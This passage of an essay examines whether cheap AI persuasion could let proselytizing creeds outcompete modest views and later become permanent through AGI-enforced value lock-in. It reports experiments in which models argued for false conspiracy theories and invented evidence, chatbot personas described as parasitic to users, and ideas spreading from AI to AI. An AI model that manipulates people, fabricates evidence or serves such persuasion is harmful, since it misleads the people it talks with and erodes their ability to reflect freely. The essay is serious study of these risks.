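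Of the 7,807 accounts with enough posts to classify, 37 percent looked human-driven, 27 percent looked autonomous and the rest were unclear. The account that founded Crustafarianism had some of the most irregular posting times. None of the six stories that made Moltbook famous started with a clearly autonomous agent, and on average 91 percent of the posts and comments about them were new posts rather than replies, as expected if people were broadcasting them. Crustafarianism therefore looks more like a joke that a person told through an AI than a faith that AIs spread, though timing is indirect evidence and most of the 22,020 agents had posted too little for Li to classify.

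### Whether harm to believers limits spread

Lopez called the Spiral personas parasitic because they seemed to harm the people who spread them. Biologists have a reason to expect limits on such harm, since a pathogen that kills its host too quickly has little time to infect anyone else. Jan Kulveit argues in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* that the same trade-off between harm and spread has restrained harmful beliefs.

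Kulveit gives an example from southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise from the dead, bring better cattle and drive out the British. Disease was already killing the herds, which made the prophecy easier to believe. By Kulveit's figures, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved to death. Nobody seems to hold the belief today, and Kulveit's explanation is that it destroyed the community that held it.

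A reader pointed out that there are now more than nine million Xhosa. They outlived the belief, so it cannot have died out simply for lack of hosts. A more natural explanation is that the prophecy promised the ancestors would come, which anyone could check, and they did not. A creed that promised its rewards in the next life could not be disproved this way. The Xhosa case fits the idea that ruinous beliefs disappear, but it is poor evidence that they disappear because their believers die.

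In the two-view model, when a conversation costs $10, members win too few converts in a lifetime to replace themselves, even if the creed does them no harm. At ten cents, each member wins about one convert a year while the creed is small. The creed could then ruin its members after two years and still double with each round of recruits, because each member would already have won about two converts.

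Easier persuasion therefore allows more harmful creeds to spread, even if no AI ever believes them. The Shakers, who were celibate, could have kept up their numbers if recruiting had been easy enough.

Visible harm to its members might still hold such a creed back, because a neighbor who has lost his job and his marriage since joining will not persuade many people at the door. Delegating the recruiting to an AI weakens this check too, since the people who receive the letters may never meet the man whose AI sends them. That distance can hide the harm he has suffered, just as it can hide a missionary's lack of sacrifice. His recruiting would also continue if his AI kept writing after he had collapsed.

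### Ideas that spread through AIs

Kulveit expects the limit to fail more completely. A virus that circulates mainly in one species can be deadly to another it infects occasionally, because it does not need the second species to survive. He argues that if ideas came to spread mainly from AI to AI, nothing would stop them from becoming arbitrarily bad for people.

He gives a harmless example of an idea that spread partly through AI. In May 2024, Google's AI advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to add glue to the sauce, an idea it took from an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AIs were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. Human cooks would never have settled on this recipe. But people wrote both the joke and the article, and presumably few adopted the recipe, so the example doesn't show a culture that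 no longer needs people.

The claim belongs to a wider account called gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI seizing power. On this account, culture has stayed roughly compatible with human welfare because ideas that helped their holders tended to spread as those people prospered, and communities that took up ruinous ideas tended to lose out to others. Both processes depend on people creating ideas, choosing among them and passing them on. AI is the first technology that could take over all these roles. It could also produce and test new ideas faster than societies learn to resist the dangerous ones.

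*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that such a decline would start in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence that it has already begun, the paper cites social media algorithms that have radicalized political debate. But those algorithms compete for human attention. They show that software can change which ideas spread among people, which is a much weaker claim than that ideas don't need people.

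In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas uses the comparison with disease to make testable predictions. He distinguishes the chatbot character from the pattern of text and behavior that can spread through both people and models. The character can be kind and sincere even when the pattern that produces it harms users. Douglas predicts that the amount of harm will depend on how the pattern spreads.

| How the pattern spreads | What it depends on | Harm to people that Douglas expects |
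|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship with one user | The user staying well enough to keep talking | Low, and perhaps a benefit |
| Users who post prompts and manifestos online | The user staying well enough to post | Higher |
| Text that enters the training data of later models | Somebody having uploaded it | Highest of the routes that use people |
| Messages from one AI to another | No person at all | No limit, but not necessarily high |

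Douglas expected these routes to produce distinct strains in time, some suited to long companionship and others to rapid posting. He also expected features that help a pattern spread, such as calls for AI rights, to last longer than decorations such as spirals. If AI developers tried to suppress the patterns, he thought versions that could evade suppression would appear within months. With less confidence, he expected harm to split into many quiet cases that did little damage and some dramatic ones.

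Douglas chose late 2026 to check the first prediction. If the personas still looked alike and appealed to the same sort of person, that would count against strong selection. That date has arrived, but the evidence described here cannot settle the question. Lopez's cases all come from 2025, and a fair test would need a second survey that sorted new cases by route. Moltbook involved a new platform and new symbols, but it hardly counts as a new strain if people were behind it. Douglas also allowed that strains would take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small, so even a clear negative result would not count heavily against his prediction.

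He lists several ways the comparison with parasites could mislead. Patterns of text can mix far more freely than genes, so stable strains may never form. Models, unlike parasites, can reason about what works. Companies can also replace the model that a pattern depends on, as OpenAI briefly did in August 2025, whereas few parasites lose their main host overnight.

Several of Kulveit's readers pointed out that harmful ideas would not necessarily take over even if the limit on harm disappeared. One noted that most of the world's ideas do not need Xhosa people to spread, yet have not evolved to destroy them. Another asked why a belief that no longer depended on people should be hostile to them rather than indifferent. Douglas concedes that it is unclear whether such ideas would become harmful. He leans toward worry because many of the worst human pandemics came from animals, but this evidence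 leaves out the animal diseases that never took hold in people.

Indifference could still be dangerous if ideas competed for things that people need. An idea that spread through AIs would do better with more computing power, electricity and money, and people own most of these. Kulveit thinks mass self-destruction is less likely than people being persuaded to put their resources into spreading the winning ideas. His examples include belief systems that treat AIs as humanity's rightful heirs, and ideologies whose followers claim to have solved morality and then ask for sacrifices.

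This version fits the rest of the argument better because it also works with intent-aligned AI. Such an AI will spread an idea only if a user asks it to, so the idea's spread still depends on people who will pay for the AI. They can do that even if they are lonely, ill or badly mistaken. Selection would then favor creeds whose members stayed solvent and generous, and how the rest of their lives went would matter much less.

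One of Kulveit's readers accepted that many people would waste their resources in this way but did not see it as a special kind of catastrophe. The reader argued that people already use what they have far less well than they could, and that losing a fortune to an AI-made ideology would be one more example. This reply is fair if the losses affect only the people who choose them, but weaker if each loss pays for an AI that recruits the next person.

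## Whether truer and more modest views can hold their own

People who are right can use AI to persuade too. The argument's fourth premise is that being right does not help a view enough to make up for recruiting less. In the two-view model, a view whose holders spend a tenth as much on recruiting must be ten times as convincing to keep its share, so it matters how much more convincing true views are.

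Truth might help a view because true claims survive checking, because good arguments convince more people, or because false beliefs harm the people who hold them. Most experiments so far test whether good arguments convince more people.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024 the psychologist Thomas Costello and his collaborators reported that a short conversation with an AI could lastingly reduce belief in a conspiracy theory. In later experiments, the AI succeeded mainly by offering relevant facts, and it worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

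Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether talking with an AI could weaken belief in theories so new that hardly anyone had debunked them. Within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, they recruited 1,514 Americans who suspected a plot. The conversation lowered belief in the person's own theory by about 7 points out of 100, compared with a chat about something else, and it worked better than a list of the known facts. In the Trump case, where almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution.

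The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, people who had talked to the debunking AI were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But about a month after the Kirk experiment, participants who had talked to the AI were no less suspicious than others about a church shooting in Michigan.

In all these experiments the AI argued only against conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also had it argue for them. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. In the first three experiments, a fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

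| AI and its instructions | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | +20.9 | −18.5 |

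Truth had no consistent advantage unless someone told the AI to be truthful. Debunking produced more very large changes in belief. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while only 7 percent moved that far towards it. False beliefs were also easy to undo. After a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But they heard the correction immediately, and followers of a creed who were taught to avoid critics might not.

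Telling the AI to use only true claims cut its power to promote conspiracies by about two-thirds. In 15 percent of those conversations it never really argued for the conspiracy, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against it. A fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it. Developers can therefore build AI that favors truth, but a recruiter can choose a different model. Even with the instruction to use only true claims, the debunking AI was only about 2.4 times as effective as the promoting one, partly because carefully selected true facts can mislead.

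True views fared better in what people were willing to pass on. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After a debunking conversation, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22. After a promoting conversation, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by less than 9 points with three of the models and fell with GPT-5.2.

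This result bears on whether converts recruit others, since a new believer who is too embarrassed to speak up won't recruit anyone. Costello and colleagues think people may be protecting their reputations. If so, that concern holds people back less when their creed makes speaking up a duty, and less still when an AI speaks for them under another name.

### Persuasive settings and accurate ones

The large British study of political persuasion shows that AIs set up to persuade can make more false claims even when nobody asks for them. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims by the AIs. On average, 16 percent were inaccurate, but the estimate was 29.7 percent when every setting was chosen for persuasion. The newer of the two GPT-4o versions was more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

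The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of packing more claims into each conversation. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This test is fairly weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the results suggest that a recruiter who cares only about converts has little reason to lie or to check whether the claims are true.

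*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much easier it is to persuade people of right answers than wrong ones, using questions with definite answers, mostly in physics, probability and logic. Participants answered each question, discussed it with an advisor who argued for either the right or the wrong answer, and then answered again. In one experiment, human advisors who disagreed with a participant persuaded them 65 percent of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33 percent when arguing for the wrong one. For GPT-5 the figures were 78 and 63 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

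Arguing for the right answer therefore made human advisors about twice as successful, and the AI perhaps a quarter more successful. The sample was too small to establish that this advantage differed between humans and the AI. The human figure also includes people defending answers they thought were wrong. Those who argued for their own original answer succeeded 56 percent of the time when it was right and 43 percent when it was wrong. Missionaries are more like this group, since they generally believe what they preach.

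Truth's advantage also depended on how confident the listener was. Pooling their experiments with AI, Jones and colleagues estimate that it was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50 percent sure of their first answer and 17 points for people who were 90 percent sure. Among people whose first answer was right, the AI won over an estimated 82 percent of those who were 50 percent sure and 60 percent of those who were 90 percent sure. People committed to a well-founded view would therefore have some protection, but the lonely and doubtful people whom the missionaries' assistant looks for would have very little.

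### Evolved wariness

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gives a general reason to expect people to resist bad messages. Listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to produce some effect, and a falsehood may produce it just as well. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. Since people do rely heavily on what others tell them, Sperber and colleagues infer that the ability to communicate evolved together with an ability to judge whom and what to believe, which they call epistemic vigilance.

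Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. The paper compares it to walking down a crowded street, where people stroll without fear because everyone pays a little attention to everyone else. Listeners similarly check, mostly without noticing, whether a message fits what they already know and whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning.

Hugo Mercier, a co-author, later extended the idea in his book *Not Born Yesterday*. *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, his page about the book, describes nearly all attempts at mass persuasion as failures, including those by religious leaders. The hundreds of hours of work behind each Latter-day Saint convert are consistent with that. But a creed can still grow with a low success rate if each attempt takes little enough effort. Wariness changes which view wins only if people are warier of false or missionary messages than of true or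 modest ones.

Truer and more modest views may well hold their own among people. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) grants that Mercier is right about human speakers, because a confident person who turns out to be wrong loses some reputation. This makes confidence a useful sign that a speaker is right. An AI trained to please its readers can sound just as confident but has no reputation at stake in the conversation. On this account, people's wariness still works, but the signs it relies on have become less informative.

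The experiments by Jones and colleagues support this objection. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they soon stopped following an AI that was always wrong. In one experiment, it won them over only 21 percent of the time by the last question, compared with 67 percent for an AI that had always been right. People rarely get such feedback on questions about how to live, and without it the experiment found no reliable difference between the two AIs (48 percent for the one that had always been wrong and 38 percent for the one that had always been right).

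*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) proposes that people who recognize the limits of their knowledge start to scrutinize a claim sooner. That would help them keep their views, but humility about what one knows is different from modesty about converting others, and a person can have either without the other.

### The cost of being wrong

A driver with false beliefs about brakes will probably discover the mistake, but people check less carefully when little depends on the answer. Sperber and colleagues discuss an experiment in which the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his collaborators showed people statements supposedly about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them which were false. People who were distracted at that moment tended to remember the false statements as true. When other researchers repeated the experiment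 with statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

Jones and Bergen describe a similar position in the wider debate about gullibility, that people's mistakes mostly concern beliefs with little concrete effect on their lives. This is reassuring about practical beliefs, such as whether brakes work, but much less so about religious ones. Many of the claims that distinguish religions, such as what happens after death, have no practical test. A creed can combine false claims of this kind with entirely sensible ones about farming and medicine.

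When false beliefs do cause harm, AI can make persuasion so easy that a creed wins many converts before the harm appears. Leaving the recruiting to AI can also hide that harm from the next convert.

The harm from mistaken values often falls on someone other than the person who holds them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that societies became less cruel to many groups because those groups protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens cannot do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. If that is a terrible wrong, the people responsible may never suffer for it. Conversely, honesty and generosity can make a person poorer without being mistakes.

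### Arguments about values

Two recent experiments suggest that AI can move moral views in whichever direction its operator chooses. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two AIs. One reasoned from deontology, here meaning rules that people should never break, and the other from utilitarianism, which favours whatever produces the most well-being overall. Each AI moved people towards its own theory by a similar amount, and most of the change remained two weeks later.

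Philosophers have argued over these theories for centuries, and the one closer to the truth, whichever it is, had no obvious advantage here. But neither AI reduced people's sympathy for the other theory. Participants seem to have given one kind of reason more weight without abandoning the other, which is a smaller change than conversion.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot could make people judge wrongdoing more strictly or more leniently for at least two weeks. The study had only 53 participants, and its chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, although extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway. The researchers say that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but the comparison cases had ratings near the middle of the scale, so they could not show such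 a drift directly.

Truth can still influence values that rest on factual claims. If the missionaries' letters claim that prayer cures diabetes, an AI can help the neighbor check. People may also change their minds about eating meat after learning how farms treat animals. But a creed's followers can drop a claim that keeps proving false and keep the duty to recruit. Selection would then favor creeds that make few checkable claims, or mostly true ones, without favoring better values.

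### Christiano and Kokotajlo on "attractive" values

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, told Kokotajlo in a discussion of *Persuasion Tools* that he did not think the problem was about AI. Some values, which he called "attractive", have an advantage because it is easy to persuade people of them or because they do well in competition with others. The most attractive values after a new technology arrives will probably resemble the most attractive ones just before, so they should already be common. He also did not think persuasion could spread an absurd goal, such as filling the world with paperclips, because people campaigning for it would be at a big disadvantage.

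Christiano described the usual hope that deliberation makes "smarter" forms of people's current values more attractive than random bad ones. The worry is that this might stop being true if conditions change suddenly. If technology determines which values are attractive, people have little reason to accept whichever values the next technology favors, and some reason to care which technologies come first. He added that what matters is how fast persuasion improves relative to other skills that shape the future. If any improvement in persuasion were a problem, people should worry about education too, since it makes them better at arguing.

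Kokotajlo agreed with much of this but doubted that ideas adapt quickly enough. If technology changes faster than ideas evolve, the values best suited to the new conditions may not be common yet. Even without a sudden change, he saw no clear reason to expect attractive values to be good. He thought beliefs were somewhat safer than values because reality corrects them more easily, though many false beliefs are attractive.

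The two-view model gives Kokotajlo some support. If families pass on the modest view more reliably than the missionary one, the missionary view can be rare today because recruiting takes a lot of effort, and then spread quickly once recruiting takes less.

Christiano's word "attractive" also covers both how convincing a value is and how hard its holders recruit. Careful thought might make a good value more convincing, but it does not make its holders recruit harder. They might even recruit less if thinking longer leaves them less sure.

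Forethought considers past moral progress weak evidence that deliberation works, partly because people today learned their standards from the same history they are judging. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, or because trading partners pressed each other to conform. Political pressure may change values too. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Latter-day Saints announced a revelation against polygamy, and most members now disapprove of the practice. Neither economic fit nor outside pressure gives much reason to expect further moral progress in a world where AI does most of the work.

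AI could also make deliberation far better by finding errors and raising considerations that no human has thought of. Forethought expects this but doubts that most people will want to act on the results. Politicians tend to choose advisors who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and many people may use AI in the same way.

### True views that recruit and modest views that are wrong

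So far, "truer" and "more modest" have gone together, but they are separate qualities. Campaigners against slavery were right, and they worked hard to convert others. Britain even pressed other countries to give up the slave trade. A family that privately believes illness is a punishment for sin has a modest but false view. Much moral progress has come from people who thought they had a duty to change minds, so a world without proselytizing values might have had less of it.

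Selection for recruiting therefore favors true and false views equally if they include a duty to spread them, so it does not select directly against truth. It harms modest views, whether true or false, and especially doubt, because a person who thinks a moral question is still open has little reason to convert anybody to an answer. If the question really is open, selection favors people who are more certain than the evidence allows.

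People with modest views can sometimes recruit others without giving up their modesty, depending on why they are modest. Those who think each person has to reach a conclusion alone can still urge others to think carefully, or argue that everyone should let others decide freely. They would then be recruiting for a rule about persuasion, not for their own way of life. Those who doubt their own conclusions can publicize the reasons for doubt. Recruiting is harder for people who believe their tradition belongs only to those born into it, because seeking converts would contradict the tradition.

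All of them can correct false claims and answer questions. The choirmaster's community could ask its assistant to reply to errors in the missionaries' letters without inviting anyone to join the choir. This might keep some members from leaving, but it would attract few new ones and wouldn't counter letters that contain no errors. If the community sent equally persistent letters of its own, it might keep its numbers but stop being modest.

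### What "truer" means for values

Moral realists believe some values are correct whatever anybody thinks of them. They object to selection for recruiting because it does not depend on which values are correct. A correct value might win, but only by luck or because its holders also recruited hard. A realist would not object to missionaries for the correct values and might want more of them.

Realism also gives less hope for deliberation than it first seems to. Forethought argues that the correct view, if there is one, would probably strike most people as strange, even alien. They might come to believe it but not care. If believing it would force them to care, they might prefer not to learn what it is. The correct view could therefore be unattractive even in a world without proselytizing.

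An anti-realist denies that there are moral facts of this kind. In the simplest version of this view, one outcome is better than another if the speaker prefers it. The choirmaster can then complain that the future will not be the one he wants, but a missionary who failed could make the same complaint. A neighbor who has converted may have no complaint, since he now prefers his new life.

More careful anti-realists measure people's values by what those people would want after reflecting in a way they themselves endorse. This view still allows a serious complaint, because a year of persuasive letters may lead the neighbor to values he would never have reached through his own reflection. The letters may even change what he counts as a good argument, so that he later approves of how he was persuaded. So the natural standard is the way of reflecting he would have chosen before the letters began.

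By that standard, people don't all have the same values to lose, so each convert's loss has to be judged separately. Forethought points out that even two people who became utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best, and that people also differ in how they want to reflect. If the neighbor would have chosen the missionary faith after years of his own careful thought, he has lost nothing by this standard, though a realist would still want to know whether the faith was right.

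## From a spreading advantage to fixed values

If the neighbor's conversion was a loss by his own standards, he or his grandchildren might still undo it. People have abandoned dominant beliefs many times. The argument's fifth premise is that such reversals could become very unlikely before people have finished working out what they value.

### What would count as lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define lock-in as an event that greatly reduces the uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Human extinction would be one example, and global value lock-in is another. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might still end up with many different values, but afterward they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt any others.

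Value lock-in is defined in terms of powerful actors, so it doesn't depend only on how many people hold a creed. A creed that won over nine people in ten could still lose its position later, while one with very few members could lock in its values if those members controlled the world's armies and AI systems.

A society's ruling values can also be locked in if it is free to replace them but never wants to. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition therefore treats a ruler's rash decision the same as the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to argument. The fifth premise concerns lock-in that comes too early for such reflection.

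The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed an ideal called the long reflection. The economist Robin Hanson quotes his description of it in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). Humanity would first make itself safe from calamity, then spend many centuries debating what a good life is before doing anything irreversible, such as fixing its values or spreading across the stars. According to Finnveden and colleagues, such a period might have no clear end. People could slowly grow more confident over hundreds of years, until they were very unlikely to change course.

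Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far, and expects little more from it in the future. Easy persuasion by AI adds a different problem, because a long reflection consists largely of people talking to each other and is therefore open to anyone who wants to recruit. Even if people were safe from war and disease for a thousand years, they could still spend that time arguing with AIs sent by missionaries.

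### Why large majorities have not been enough

Rulers have often tried to make a religion permanent. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten ended the worship of every god but Aten and tried to erase the names of some of the others. After his death the old practices gradually returned, and people demolished many of his monuments. Pope Innocent III had more success with his crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, according to MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Less than two centuries later, the Catholic Church began losing much of northern Europe to Protestantism, which the printing press helped spread.

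Finnveden and colleagues give four reasons why past governments failed to last: foreigners intervened, leaders aged and died, new technology favored new values, and subjects rebelled. It is unclear how much aging and death contributed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without aging. Both could be right, since new leaders may bring new ideas even if most of their predecessors lost power for reasons other than age.

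Popular majorities can also shrink without a war or a revolution, as the Christian majority in the United States has done.

Some leads do last for centuries. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, points out in a forum post that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years. Finnveden and colleagues reserve the term "global value lock-in" for outcomes that last at least millions of years, so this example falls far short. A thousand years under bad values would still be a disaster for the people who lived through them.

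### Tools that could make values last

MacAskill argues that values have kept changing mainly because people cannot control what their successors will believe and because unexpected events upset their plans. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a person can, could weaken both causes.

Suppose the leaders of a country want their creed to rule it forever. They write a constitution and train an AGI to understand and enforce it. Police and military robots follow this constitution, look for anyone building robots that do not, and refer hard cases to the AGI. The leaders store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single attack can destroy them all. The working systems may change as they learn, so technicians periodically restart an original copy to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to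 interpret the US Constitution.

Finnveden and colleagues include reverence for a particular religion among the goals that such a system could preserve. They think an institution could probably remove almost all internal drift, though they are less sure of this than of its ability to store its values or defend itself. A very cautious institution could ban any line of thought that might lead to drift, which would end progress in philosophy. Tomasik is more doubtful in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, where he argues that preserving goals in complicated, chaotic systems looks very difficult and that it is unclear whether a future civilization will manage it.

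Using AI to win converts and then make those gains permanent requires AI that reliably does what its owners want. Success at intent alignment would therefore give proselytizers a tool for both.

Another way to preserve values is to choose what the next generation believes. MacAskill expects most new beings after AGI to be AIs, whose designers will pick their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictator would not have to watch his subjects if he knew none of them would ever want to rebel. Values could also stop changing without a dictator, if all parents made sure their children shared their values. If moral progress depends partly on young people forming their values afresh, that progress would slow or stop.

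If upbringing fixed everyone's values for life, nobody could recruit adults to either of the two views in the earlier model. Each view's share would then depend on how many children its holders had, or how many AIs they built. A creed that counted AIs as members could grow by building AIs that believed in it, which takes computers and money but no persuasion.

Adults might also fix their own beliefs. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses to become so certain of his faith that no evidence could ever change his mind. Communities might pressure their members to do this as proof of loyalty. The method would be clearest for digital people, whose beliefs are stored as code. For biological people, it would take far more knowledge of the brain than anyone has now.

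A missionary creed could make the procedure part of joining without a government's help. Suppose a conversation costs $3 in the two-view model and 5 percent of view A's members drift away each year. A loses people faster than it wins them, so it dies out. If every member made the belief permanent, nobody would drift away and B could win nobody back. A would then grow by about 3.3 percent a year at first, and would go from 1 percent of the population to half in about 140 years. Undergoing the procedure would also be a credible sign of sincerity, since few people with doubts would agree to it. Holders of modest values could protect themselves in the same way, but someone who is modest because a question still seems open couldn't, because they have no answer to make permanent.

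MacAskill adds that people, or digital copies of them, might stop dying. With this technology, Stalin could have trained an AI to imitate him and put a copy in every government, police and army post. Hanson replies that living forever does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries, yet their values often change greatly. Immortality would therefore help a creed last only if its leaders could also avoid changing their minds.

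A group would not need all these tools at the start. Rulers who were secure for ten years could use that time to develop ways to stay in power for another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues describe the same process and add that the rulers could postpone much of the cost, and even deciding which values to fix. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

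### Two clocks

How much a lead in recruiting matters depends on how long a view takes to become dominant and how long it will be before anyone can make values permanent.

MacAskill reported in August 2025 that the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100. Many forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. AGI is only a rough marker for the second clock, because Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that it would make highly stable institutions possible immediately. But MacAskill expects AGI to speed up research so much that many of the relevant technologies would follow within years or decades.

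The table shows the share of the population that would hold view A after 5, 18 and 50 years in the two-view model, if 1 percent held it at the start. Eighteen years from now is about 2045.

| Price of a conversation | A's share after 5 years | After 18 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1.05% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| $3, about the present cost | 1.2% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| $1 | 1.6% | 4.9% | 48% |
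| $0.10, if people listen to 50 approaches a year | 5.8% | 37% | 84% |
| $0.10, if people listen to every approach | 48% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

At the present price, a small creed would still be small when the tools arrived, even if that took fifty years. It could become dominant by 2045 only if the price fell about thirtyfold very soon and people were willing to listen to far more than fifty approaches a year. The cost of finding listeners, which makes up most of the $3, has not fallen that sharply.

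A creed that starts out large needs much less time. Starting from 30 percent, view A would reach half the population in 28 years at $3 and in about 9 years at $1. But the model assumes that every member recruits and nobody leaves, which is far from true of the largest religions.

How fast a creed spreads and when lock-in happens are also linked. Better AI would probably make persuasion cheaper and lock-in possible at about the same time, leaving a new creed little time to grow in between. A fast-growing creed might also frighten others into acting sooner. MacAskill lists "highly persuasive new ideologies" among the upheavals that would give people in power a reason to secure their positions.

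The forum post *a model of value drift* examines a similar temptation. If knowledge keeps growing, it is usually better to leave a lasting decision to later generations. But those generations may have different values, so people may decide too early unless someone acts on behalf of everyone. Holders of a modest view that was losing members every year would have a strong reason to fix their values while they still had power. If they did, missionary creeds would have caused a premature lock-in of values other than their own.

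### One creed or many closed communities

If the missionary view did win, everyone in power might share a single creed. The people living under it would not necessarily feel coerced. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a dictatorship after AGI would probably support it sincerely, because someone would have designed them to.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes feared a very different result, in which many communities are closed off from each other. Parents might choose an AI tutor that taught their own views and a filter that removed everyone else's. Many parents already care about political differences within the family. Barnes reports that in 2016, about 25 percent of people in Britain and 40 percent in the United States said they would be upset if their child married someone from the opposing political party.

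In 2021, Barnes wrote several scenarios for the following ten years. In the pessimistic one, people might need protective filters to stay sane, and ideological groups might become almost completely isolated. In the central one, which was much milder, people were more polarized and some AI-assisted cults had appeared. About 1 percent of people had given money to such a cult or regularly talked with an AI that promoted one.

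Complete isolation would end selection for recruiting, since missionaries cannot convert people they cannot reach. Modest communities could survive behind their filters, much as the Amish have by living apart. But communities that stayed open would keep losing members to missionaries, so the ones that lasted would tend to be the most closed.

Isolation would also make shared reflection almost impossible. If one community discovered a serious moral mistake that all of them were making, the others could not tell its honest arguments from manipulation, and their filters would probably block both. Barnes expected such groups to cooperate poorly on dangers that threatened everyone, and perhaps to expand without agreeing how to share what they found.

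These communities would be permanent only if they could also keep out armies. MacAskill thinks advanced technology might make territory much easier to defend than to conquer, especially in space. Groups could then keep whatever they started with indefinitely. If star systems were auctioned, a creed would get a share in proportion to its wealth, but a creed that had recruited heavily would do much better if they were divided equally per person.

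### If values stopped drifting

Paul Christiano argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that values drift partly because people cannot copy them accurately. Parents may want their children to share their values, but each generation starts with a new set. A foundation can grow only by hiring, so its values drift back toward those of the people it can hire. Christiano thought direct control over the next generation's values was perhaps the most fundamental change machine intelligence would bring. Agents who deliberately shaped their successors could reduce drift almost to zero.

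He expected natural selection to favor patience under these conditions. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever they plan to use them for. A kind person and a selfish person who were equally patient would follow much the same strategy, so neither would have an advantage. Preferences about the near term would gradually lose influence, just as impatient investors end up with less money than patient ones.

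If he is right, the gap between missionary and modest views might close on its own, because patient holders of a modest view would recruit whenever it served their long-term goals. This works only for some modest views. Someone who wants a world full of choirs can recruit first and form the choirs later, but someone who thinks it wrong to push others toward a conclusion cannot recruit even temporarily without, by their own standards, wronging everyone they convert.

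A world without drift would preserve good and bad values equally well. Christiano was optimistic because he thought people's preferences about the far future were mostly altruistic and most people disliked the idea of locking in hasty judgments. He guessed that a compromise between everyone's long-term values might be ten times worse than an outcome based on his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

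A reader objected that people's values might change before anyone could build machines to preserve them. Christiano agreed that they could change in important ways, particularly during the transition to machine intelligence, and said he had not addressed this. He thought people would probably handle it, putting the chance above 50 percent but below 90. AI would also be making persuasion easier during that transition, so his argument is least reassuring about the years when missionary creeds might grow fastest.

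### Whether later change would wash the effects out

Many people who think about the long-term future believe that the effects of almost anything done today will eventually fade. On this view, a surge of missionary creeds in the 2030s would make no predictable difference to the world ten thousand years later.

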